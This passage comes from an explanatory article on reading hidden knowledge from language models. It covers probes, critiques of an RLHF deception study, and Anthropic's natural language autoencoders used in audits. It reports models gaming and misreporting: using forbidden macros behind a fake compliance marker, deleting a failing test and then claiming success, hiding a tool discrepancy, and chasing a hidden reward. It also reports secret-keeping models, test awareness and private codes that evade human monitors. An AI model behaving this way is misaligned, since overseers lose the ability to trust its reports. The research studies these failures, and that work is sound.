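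Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training program cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. Since neither the model nor the reward model usually had enough information to determine the right answer, the model could mainly learn only to sound right.

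Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The shortened passages alone therefore can't explain the original result, and the newer model or its step-by-step prompting probably mattered too. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

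Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that training software commonly shortens inputs, and that a scorer without the passage resembles a person with no time to read it. The comparison is reasonable, but their paper presented the training as standard without mentioning either choice. The programming result seems more reliable. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were too long and had their endings cut off, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

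So the reading experiment is good evidence that scoring by approval can reward persuasion when the scorer can't check the facts, but weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that two Llama models became more indifferent to the truth after RLHF. The reading experiment differs from the diamond vault because the AI in the vault knows about the theft, while a model that never received the relevant paragraph had no answer to withhold.

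### Reading an answer the model did not give

Other researchers have built models that have the right answer but give a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 language models, eight on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice", and when it contained "Bob", to make a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high.

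The researchers then trained probes. A probe is a simple formula that multiplies the numbers in an activation by learned weights and adds them up to give a score, here for how likely a statement is to be true. They measured each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To imitate the vault, they trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones:

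gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − AUROC for Bob's answers) ÷ (AUROC for Alice's answers − AUROC for Bob's answers)

The best method scored 0.79, compared with about 0.53 for Bob's answers and 0.87 for Alice's, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%. The right answer was still in the activations, and a probe trained without any examples involving Bob could usually find it.

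Probes on middle layers tended to follow the truth, but those on later layers sometimes followed whatever the model was about to output. Training on Alice's answers can't determine which of the two a probe learns, because her answers are both true and what the model will output. Most of the models also learned the false answers rather shallowly, through a small add-on to their existing numbers. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all of a model's numbers instead, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same group of models with the add-on.

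Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how completely a probe can go wrong for this reason. A model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same. With a rival they are opposites, so the same probe's two scores must satisfy

AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

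One model, trained with rewards, learned to lie to the rival every time. Probes trained on its conversations with the ally scored 0.006 at identifying the truth in its conversations with the rival, meaning they ranked almost every case backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still recoverable from them. A monitor that used only the first probes might wrongly conclude that the model had erased the truth.

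In another model, two probes both scored perfectly on held-out conversations with the ally. When the rival replaced the ally in the same conversations, one probe scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. The probes are almost exactly like the two reporters in the vault, and no test on the ally's conversations could have told them apart.

The successful probes also had advantages that the vault's owners lack. They trained on about twice as many examples, including lies with correct labels. The prompt stated the secret bit, so the probes may have found a copy of the input rather than something the model had inferred. When a model had to infer the bit, none of the versions Jayabahu tried lied reliably enough for a fair test.

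Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that were not built for such an experiment. They asked Chinese models 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave correct ones, so they had evidently learned the facts. When asked to judge whether its own answers were true, a censored model did almost as well as an uncensored one. Probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well with less computation. Several ways of prompting or retraining the models drew out more of the truth, but none removed all the false answers.

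One of the most effective prompts contained a made-up censored reply and ended with "Unbiased AI:" for the model to continue. This works for Tiananmen because plenty of people have written accurately about it. But the model may be predicting what an unbiased writer would say, which would make it a simulator imitating a better-informed person. For a fact that no writer has known, this method might produce only a plausible guess.

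Some newer methods train the model itself to report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives it a second persona with access to its internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains it under evaluators of varying quality, then asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Both still depend on the model generalising as intended to cases people haven't checked.

### How likely is the human simulator?

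Optimists expect ordinary training to produce the direct translator, because the predictor already represents what is happening, and reporting that may be simpler than modelling a human observer. A method that fails only in a contrived world of atoms and perfect robbers could still work on every system that people build.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether probes trained on plain statements still worked on negated ones. They failed on all six topics with a small Llama model and succeeded on all six with a 70-billion-parameter one. More capable models may represent truth more uniformly, which would make it easier to read. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on one task mostly fail on another, because the patterns they rely on have little in common.

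*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a more worrying exception. Probes that worked on several kinds of true and false statements failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Of the lies tested, these are the closest to a human simulator's answers. Probes trained on every kind of lie did detect them, but that requires labelled examples of each kind. The failure was worse in chat models than in the base models they came from, so chat training may make this kind of lie harder to detect. Even a probe that works may not detect what the model believes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is.

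Christiano and colleagues focus on the worst case, though they don't claim it is likely, because a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. This is a good reason to look for a worst-case solution, but not to reject every method that falls short of that standard. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

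Another hopeful view is that developers could train only weaker AIs, on tasks that people can break into checkable pieces, and use those AIs to help solve the problem. That would avoid the vault problem for a time, but developers would have to recognise when a system had become too capable for their checks, and in the vault the checks keep showing that the diamond is safe even when it isn't.

Mallen and colleagues make the more modest argument that a reporter can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the people watching, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose the watchers miss 10% of thefts and a reporter independently misses 10%. Only 1% would then escape both. But a human simulator misses exactly the thefts that the watchers miss, so 10% would still escape, and both the watchers and the simulator would tell the owners that nothing was wrong.

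## Anthropic's translator from Claude's activations to English

In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a translator that learns without known answers, unlike the imaginary vault's reporter, which its owners could train only on questions they could already answer. One model describes an activation in English, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call the pair a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic used it to look for hidden problems in two Claude models before releasing them.

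### Earlier readers of activations

Some older methods can describe activations only with a fixed vocabulary. The "logit lens" takes an activation from the middle of a model and passes it straight to the final step, which turns it into probabilities for the next word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most.

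A language model can also write freely about an activation if the activation takes the place of a word in its prompt. Models can do this to some extent without training, but training helps a lot. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer any question about an activation. Their training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes/no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activation.

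They then tested the oracles on models that had learned to keep secrets, although the oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. Some of the models hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In a test with concealed instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method of that kind scored 52%. In one of the three secret-keeping tests, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

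Oracles still learn from questions with known answers, so they have to generalise to answer any others. An oracle can also guess an answer from the question itself. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewording of a question raised or lowered scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked why a model had answered a request about bypassing electronic locks as it did, invented a reason to do with memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, so if its description of an English message mentions Russian, the idea did not come from the person using it.

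### From a vector to English and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts from three copies of one language model. The first, the target, produces the activations to be translated and never changes. The second becomes the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for four or five short snippets describing a vector, and the target's activation replaces one word of that prompt. The third becomes the reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description and produces a new activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this new activation is the state of a model that has just read a description, which differs from the target's activation. A final formula with learned numbers converts it into an estimate of the target's activation.

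The quantity that training reduces is the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖activation − rebuilt activation‖²

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so this is the squared distance between the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale all activations to the same length. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖activation − mean activation‖²

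A reconstructor that always produced the mean activation, whatever the description, would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. For example, if the average squared distance from the original activations were 0.50 for the mean and 0.20 for the reconstructor, the FVE would be 0.6.

Training can't start with plain copies, because the verbalizer hasn't been trained to read a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore gave both models a "warm start". They cut passages of text at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to write a summary. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

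The prompt for the summaries asked Opus 4.5 what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where the text stops, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt is leading. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so the verbalizer first learns from an onlooker's guesses about the target model. The human simulator in the vault example also answers with what an onlooker would conclude.

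The main training then repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of activations from the target as it reads ordinary text.
2. Have the verbalizer write descriptions of each one.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description back into a vector.
4. Adjust the verbalizer so that descriptions leading to a smaller error become more likely.
5. Adjust the reconstructor so that its vectors move closer to the originals.

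The reconstructor learns by regression, which fits its outputs to known targets. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it chooses words. In the driving game, the cars' messages were numbers, so the training calculation could run backwards through them. It can't run backwards through a choice between "rabbit" and "mouse", so the verbalizer has to try several descriptions and learn which ones score well. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

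The loss doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. If the verbalizer wrote gibberish that the reconstructor could decode, the pair would score just as well. In some early runs without the warm start, the text did become garbled while the FVE went up. The text is kept in English by the warm start and by a KL penalty, which in this kind of training discourages a model from straying far from the way it wrote at the start. Facebook's researchers kept their negotiating bots close to human conversations for a similar reason. The penalty preserves the style of writing but doesn't test whether the descriptions are true.

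Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that descriptions became more informative during training. They used five tests in which they could expect an activation to contain a particular fact. Scores rose on all five, though sometimes only a little, as when the score for Claude Opus 4.6 on one test went from 83% to 86%. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of the five tests, so an NLA with a higher FVE than another model's doesn't necessarily translate better.

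### A rabbit edited into a mouse

In the first case study, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier research had found that a smaller Claude model considers rhymes for the second line before writing it. At the line break, the NLA's descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They also included quotations that were not in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket".

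To test whether the rabbit mattered, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one vector from the other, and added the difference to Claude's own activation at the line break:

new activation = old activation + α × ‖old activation‖ × (difference ÷ ‖difference‖)

Here α sets the strength of the push. When α was large enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

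The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn an edited sentence into a vector that changes what Claude writes. It is weaker evidence that Claude had planned to write "rabbit", since a vector built from text about mice might make "mouse" more likely in any poem. The researchers also tried replacing Claude's activation entirely with one rebuilt from the edited text. This didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently changed the rhyme of the smaller Haiku 3.5 when they used the layer where the earlier research had located the plan.

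### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model, published with its release in February 2026, describes Claude replying in Russian to someone in distress who wrote that they were drinking vodka at 3 a.m. while their mother slept in the next room. Anthropic investigated with a free-form reader of activations, which the card calls an "activation oracle". It was apparently an early NLA.

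The translation mentioned Russian before Claude had read the word "vodka", which looks like the obvious cue. The translation at the word "next" read that the text "opens with Russian", and the one at "sitting" described broken English, probably translated from Russian. The first claim is false, because the message was entirely in English, but the Russian theme turned out to be right.

Several checks supported it. An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next", and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then translated the activations in five transcripts, in each of which Claude switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before Claude wrote in it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

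Claude seemed so fixated on the user's "real" language that the researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the best check in any of the cases, because people can read training data without interpreting activations.

### What Claude left out of its reports

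In another audit, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to run some code to get the answer. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 as the tool's result and didn't mention the discrepancy. The answer was correct, but the report would mislead a user who wanted to know whether the tool worked.

The translation suggested that Claude had worked out 491 while reading the question and had gone back to that figure instead of using the tool's output. It also contained phrases such as "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response" around the reported answer. Claude hinted at neither in what it told the user. One description mentioned "a subtly wrong answer", which is not quite right, because the sum was correct and only the report about the tool was wrong.

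Anthropic checked the first part with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for "ends in 91", which was already active before the tool ran, contributed more than a feature for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. For the second part, features connected with deception and false information were active just after the answer. When the researchers had Claude continue the conversation as the user, it wrote lines like "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?".

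The translation referred to deception at the answer but not at the words before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore conclude that Claude noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. If so, the false report began as an error, which Claude apparently recognised but did not correct.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from April 2026, describes a case that looks more deliberate. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The variable did nothing in the script, and the translations described it as a "compliance marker" for possible checkers and a "trick to obscure intent". The translations also contained guesses about how a grader would inspect the file, although the model never mentioned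 a grader in anything it wrote.

This case has the weakest check. Anthropic did not test whether any reasoning about a grader affected what the model did. The script is good evidence that something was wrong, but anyone who saw a false label on a script that broke the rules would suspect an attempt to fool a checker. A verbalizer could therefore have written the same descriptions by picking up the gist of the script and guessing the rest.

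In a second case from the same card, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. For about 10% of the translated tokens, the description mentioned a grader, and one description included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". SAE features indicated awareness of breaking a rule, but none indicated awareness of a grader. Anthropic trusted the translation because grading came up so often, and suspected that its SAE had not learned a suitable feature. Anthropic may be right, but the model's instructions had mentioned a reward for passing the tests, so a verbalizer guessing from context would also have mentioned grading repeatedly.

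### Even numbers for a reward

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for the same kind of unspoken reasoning in a simpler setting, where they could intervene. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the developer's instructions contained a line of code giving a reward of 0.2 for even numbers. Claude always chose an odd number when that line was absent, but almost always chose an even one, such as 42, when it was present, and never mentioned the reward. The translations described even numbers as rewarded, mentioned a possible alignment test, and showed both odd and even answers still under consideration.

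The researchers took descriptions of the activation at the end of the reward code and changed "reward" to "penalty". As with the rabbit, they turned the edit into a vector and added it to Claude's activation only at that point. Claude still always answered with a number, but it gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random push of the same kind. The edit changed only the words about the reward, so it can't have worked just by making one answer more familiar. This is better evidence than the mouse result that a description can capture something Claude uses to decide.

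The behaviour itself is fragile, though. The share of even answers depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce the result with the public version of the model.

### An auditor looking for a hidden motive

Anthropic also measured whether NLAs help with a whole investigation. Researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score chatbots, for example by putting chocolate in every recipe. The flaws came from a fictitious Oxford paper in the model's training data. An AI auditor had to find the single motive behind dozens of the model's odd habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% with other tools.

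The NLA had never trained on text about the fictitious paper, but it had started as a copy of the model under investigation. The activation may therefore have triggered knowledge of the paper that the NLA already had, without containing the paper's name itself. The output is still useful to an auditor in that case. The results also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific habits, such as the chocolate, but not the motive behind them.

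### Measuring an unspoken suspicion

Developers test models in staged scenarios, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in real use. In one scenario, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle, and in one transcript it never wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test. But the translation of its activations from that transcript included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

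To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues translated 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses. A grading program checked whether each description referred to a test, and counted the whole transcript as "aware" if any of them did. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the program 97% of the time. This shows that the program classified the descriptions correctly, but not whether the descriptions themselves were accurate.

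By this measure, Claude suspected it was being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations with users. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never voiced a suspicion.

The percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens. If each description has a probability *p* of mentioning a test, independently of the others, then

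share of transcripts counted as aware = 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰

If one description in a thousand contained a false mention, about 5% of transcripts would look aware. Using 100 tokens per transcript instead of 50 would raise the 16% to about 29%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only to compare conditions.

Nobody can observe directly what Claude believes, so the researchers changed the conditions in three ways that should make it more or less suspicious:

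- They compared tests with real use. Only two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own programming work counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- They added a vector to Claude's activations, computed from the difference between a prompt stating that it was undergoing a test and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding the vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness.
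- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry problem, for instance, became a casual question from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, although several of the differences were too small to be reliable.

All the results went in the expected direction, even where Claude voiced almost no suspicion. But the three changes would also affect a verbalizer that only detected features typical of a test. A benchmark question resembles a benchmark whether or not Claude concludes anything from that, and the second check puts a "this is a test" vector into the activations. The evidence is therefore better support for using the measure to find suspicious-looking evaluations than for claims about what Claude thought.

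The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail scenario, Claude voiced suspicion more often than the translations showed it. The measure samples only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, but even translations of tokens right beside a stated suspicion didn't mention it. A translation with no sign of suspicion is therefore poor evidence that Claude suspected nothing.

### How often the English is false

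A verbalizer could encode information in its word choice or sentence order that the reconstructor would detect but a person would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training, so a hidden code is unlikely. But these tests might not reveal a consistent mistake, like the swap of "zebra" and "elephant" in round-trip translation.

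Rewriting the descriptions to remove contradictory claims and make them coherent lowered the FVE much more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected the drop, since this rewriting removes information. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so some false claims had evidently been helping the reconstructor.

To count false claims, the researchers ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary passages and had another model, Haiku 4.5, compare each claim with the passage. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the results in figures:

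| Kind of claim | Example, from a text about Korean history | Claims that were true |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named person or thing | The text mentions a figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Specific detail | An alleged quotation | 24% |

Most of the false claims were at least related to the passage, which makes this kind of confabulation hard to notice. For example, when a passage was about Korean historical records, one description named a particular set of Korean annals that the passage didn't mention.

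The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. This is a little surprising, because deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so training ought to favour true claims. But the effect was noisy, and related falsehoods also helped more than unrelated ones. If the reconstructor can still recover "Korean history" from the name of the wrong annals, correcting the name does little to reduce the loss. In the forum post's own experiments, one NLA reconstructs almost as well as a normal one even though nearly everything it writes is false.

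Repetition is a more useful sign. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more often true, and Anthropic's researchers look for repeated themes when they read translations. Suppose that 28% of claims about names are true and, using invented rates, that true claims recur 60% of the time and false ones 30%. A claim that recurs then has a 44% chance of being true, up from 28% but still more likely to be false than true.

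All these figures are for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. But the audits depended on claims about what Claude was planning or suspected, and there is nothing to check those against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat a translation as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

### Models the translator never trained on

Training an NLA takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Developers often retrain models for new purposes, so it matters whether a translator trained on the original model still works on the retrained one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models, using 20 versions of each that had learned to hint at a secret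 word without saying it.

| Original model | Change in FVE, neutral prompts | Change in FVE, prompts about the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.091 | +0.101 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.045 | −0.019 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.048 | −0.045 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.075 | −0.309 |

The old translators mostly still worked on versions of the models that had received only light retraining. Llama was the exception, but even there the FVE stayed comparable to that of the original Qwen model. The original NLA was no longer usable on a Qwen model that had trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens, much of it code.

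The secret words allow a direct check of whether the English is right, which a good FVE doesn't show. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied unchanged verbalizers to 12 of these secret-keeping models, and the secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14–27% of positions. To test whether the verbalizers were inferring the words from the text alone, they gave models with different secrets the same prompt, which contained none of the words. The descriptions contained the model's own word at 12–25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations. The verbalizers had also never trained on these models, so they could not have learned the secrets in training, as the NLA in Anthropic's auditing game might have.

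Torrielli and colleagues also looked for a way to read fewer descriptions. An NLA for Claude writes around 500 tokens about every activation, so translating every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. On three of four datasets, reading the descriptions at only 5% of positions, chosen by their place in the conversation, turned up a relevant one almost as often as reading all of them. A description counted as relevant if it was about the threat the auditor was looking for, whether or not its details were true.

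An auditor with both the original and retrained models can subtract one model's activation from the other's and translate the difference into English to describe what the retraining changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested whether NLAs can handle such arithmetic, using analogies such as king − man + woman, which should give "queen". At the most informative position, 80–87% of descriptions named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted one. The method then recovered most of the secret-keeping models' hidden words. One apparent success, "book", is weak evidence because the NLA mentioned books for every model.

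Extra training with a bonus for naming the secret raised the share of Qwen descriptions that named it from 9.2% to 35.8%, measured on models not used in that training. Descriptions of the concealment itself, with words like "hint" or "secret", became less common. The bonus had changed which part of the activation the translator described, and an auditor who didn't know what the secret was about might have preferred the descriptions of concealment.

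The method did worse at a vaguer task, identifying models that had learned to give bad advice on money, medicine or extreme sports. On a scale from 1 to 5, NLAs averaged 2.67, activation oracles 3.18 and the best method for comparing models 3.55. An AI agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA descriptions usually opened with a text's genre and format, such as a "blog-style article tone", and mentioned financial advice only in passing. The agent that read them treated the repeated remarks about format as the main finding and mostly overlooked the advice.

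## Can a reader tell a true translation from a false one?

Many of the specific claims in an NLA's descriptions are false. An auditor with two accounts of what a model is doing could still use a description to reject the wrong one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well descriptions help with this, and proved that no reconstruction score, however high, can show whether they do.

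### Two words change places

Suppose an activation means that a model expects a reward for giving an even number, and an NLA describes it correctly. Now suppose we change the NLA so that the verbalizer swaps the words "reward" and "penalty" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it reads the text.

| | Original NLA | NLA with swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Expects a reward for an even number" | "Expects a penalty for an even number" |
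| What the reconstructor works from | "Expects a reward for an even number" | "Expects a reward for an even number" |
| Rebuilt activation | The same | The same |
| What a person believes | Something true | Something false |

The general proof takes one line. Let *V* be the verbalizer, *R* the reconstructor and *s* any reversible rule that gives each text its own replacement. The new verbalizer applies *s* to everything it writes, and the new reconstructor undoes it:

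*R*(*s*⁻¹(*s*(*V*(activation)))) = *R*(*V*(activation))

Every rebuilt activation stays the same, so the FVE does too. But a person doesn't apply *s*⁻¹, and what they learn depends on whether the verbalizer uses words the way they do. If *s* scrambled the texts at random, a reader would learn nothing from them, even though the FVE would be the same.

The proof shows that such NLAs can exist, but not that training produces them. The warm start and the penalty for straying from the original writing style make a wholesale swap unlikely. However, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports smaller deviations in a toy setting. Dingeto trained NLAs on a small model that read stories and market scenes built from templates, so it was possible to work out exactly what each activation could contain. In all five standard runs, the NLA developed "private codes", false wording that the reconstructor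 still relied on. One code even filled a template slot that the model had not yet read.

Dingeto confirmed that the codes were private by testing a second reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output before. It relied on only 8–23% of the claims in the coded slots, compared with 53–89% for the original reconstructor. Both reconstructors relied on the true claims.

An NLA can also write falsehoods without any systematic swap. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started one NLA from implausible descriptions. A language model judged only 0.7% of that NLA's claims plausible, yet its FVE reached 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal NLA. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

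### Finding the right state and rejecting a false account

Denamganaï distinguishes two things a description might let a reader do. Identification is working out which activation the description belongs to, and discrimination is telling a true account of that activation from a similar but false one.

Training requires only something like identification, because the loss compares the rebuilt activation with a single original and the reconstructor never has to choose between competing accounts. Suppose a user asks about trademarks, and a description that mentions trademarks gives an error of 0.20, one that mentions copyright gives 0.21, and one about cooking gives 0.90. Training would strongly discourage the description about cooking but would hardly distinguish between the other two. That difference might matter a great deal to an auditor investigating what legal advice the model gave.

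Denamganaï only conjectures the stronger claim that this kind of training must produce descriptions that discriminate poorly. Dingeto's audit of the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B supports it. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a lower bound, because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

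Identification, by contrast, can be nearly perfect. Sviatoslav Chalnev, who independently developed a similar translator, found that its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Denamganaï quotes Chalnev as saying that this mostly confirms "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

### A line-up of accounts

To measure both abilities, Denamganaï used real conversations between people and chatbots, 96 for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. The released NLAs described one activation from near the end of each. The test then had four steps:

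1. A language model read the conversation and wrote short, true accounts of its topic, its genre, what the user did and what the assistant did.
2. The same model wrote up to eight fluent rivals to each account by changing one or two claims. For example, a "reality-shifting adventure" became a "time-traveling adventure".
3. Automatic checks removed rivals that the conversation might support.
4. A judge, which was a different language model, read the NLA's description and chose the account that followed from it.

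The score is the share of rivals that the true account beats, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, but a judge might do better by noticing that a rival reads like an edited sentence. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with the description of a different conversation and used that score as the floor:

gain = (score − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

With Qwen's descriptions, the judge scored 0.615, compared with a floor of 0.563. This gain of 0.052 was 12% of the possible gain of 0.437. In the identification test, the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations.

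| Reader and what it read | Gain at identifying the conversation | Gain at rejecting rivals | Same, with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, full conversation | 95% | 99.7% | 92% |
| Judge, Qwen descriptions | 73% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Judge, Gemma descriptions | | 26% | 25% |
| Qwen's reconstructor, Qwen descriptions | 58% | 18% | 2% |
| Probe, Qwen activations | 74% | 17% | 5% |

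All the methods that read Qwen's activations or descriptions identified the conversation, with gains of 58–74%, except a small program that checks whether one text follows from another. They were much worse at rejecting rival accounts. Denamganaï used the reconstructor as a reader by comparing the vector it produced for the description with the vector it produced for each account. It seemed at first to do better than the judge, but its advantage disappeared when the true account was in different words, so it had mostly been responding to wording.

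The judge was evidently capable of the task. Given the conversation itself, it rejected almost every rival, though partly because the automatic checks had already removed rivals that a similar judge might accept. When Denamganaï planted a nonsense word in both the description and the true account, the judge scored 0.976.

Private codes don't explain the failure either. Gemma's reconstructor worked about as well on Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did. Gemma's reconstructor did have an advantage on Gemma's descriptions, but only when the true account kept its original wording. Other translators did no better overall. The judge gained 19% from an activation oracle's answers about Gemma, and at most 7% from the logit lens. The oracle result may understate what oracles can do, because this one was only asked to "Describe this text." and was used at a layer it wasn't trained on.

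Part of the problem probably lies in the activation, since one vector near the end of a long conversation may not retain whether the adventure involved shifting reality or travelling through time. The probe's poor result suggests this, and Dingeto concludes that most of the missing details are absent from the activations of the same Qwen model. If so, a faithful translator would leave the details out, but an NLA fills them in.

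The test is also harder than a real audit in one respect, because the judge had only one description per conversation, while Anthropic's researchers read many descriptions and look for recurring themes. No people took part, so the results don't show how well a trained human auditor would do.

### The hint that the descriptions left out

A reader can tell whether a conversation was about trademarks by reading it, without an NLA. Denamganaï proves that for any fact that the conversation determines, a description of an activation can't contain information that the conversation lacks. An NLA could be more useful for facts about how the model reached its answer, so Denamganaï also tested one such fact.

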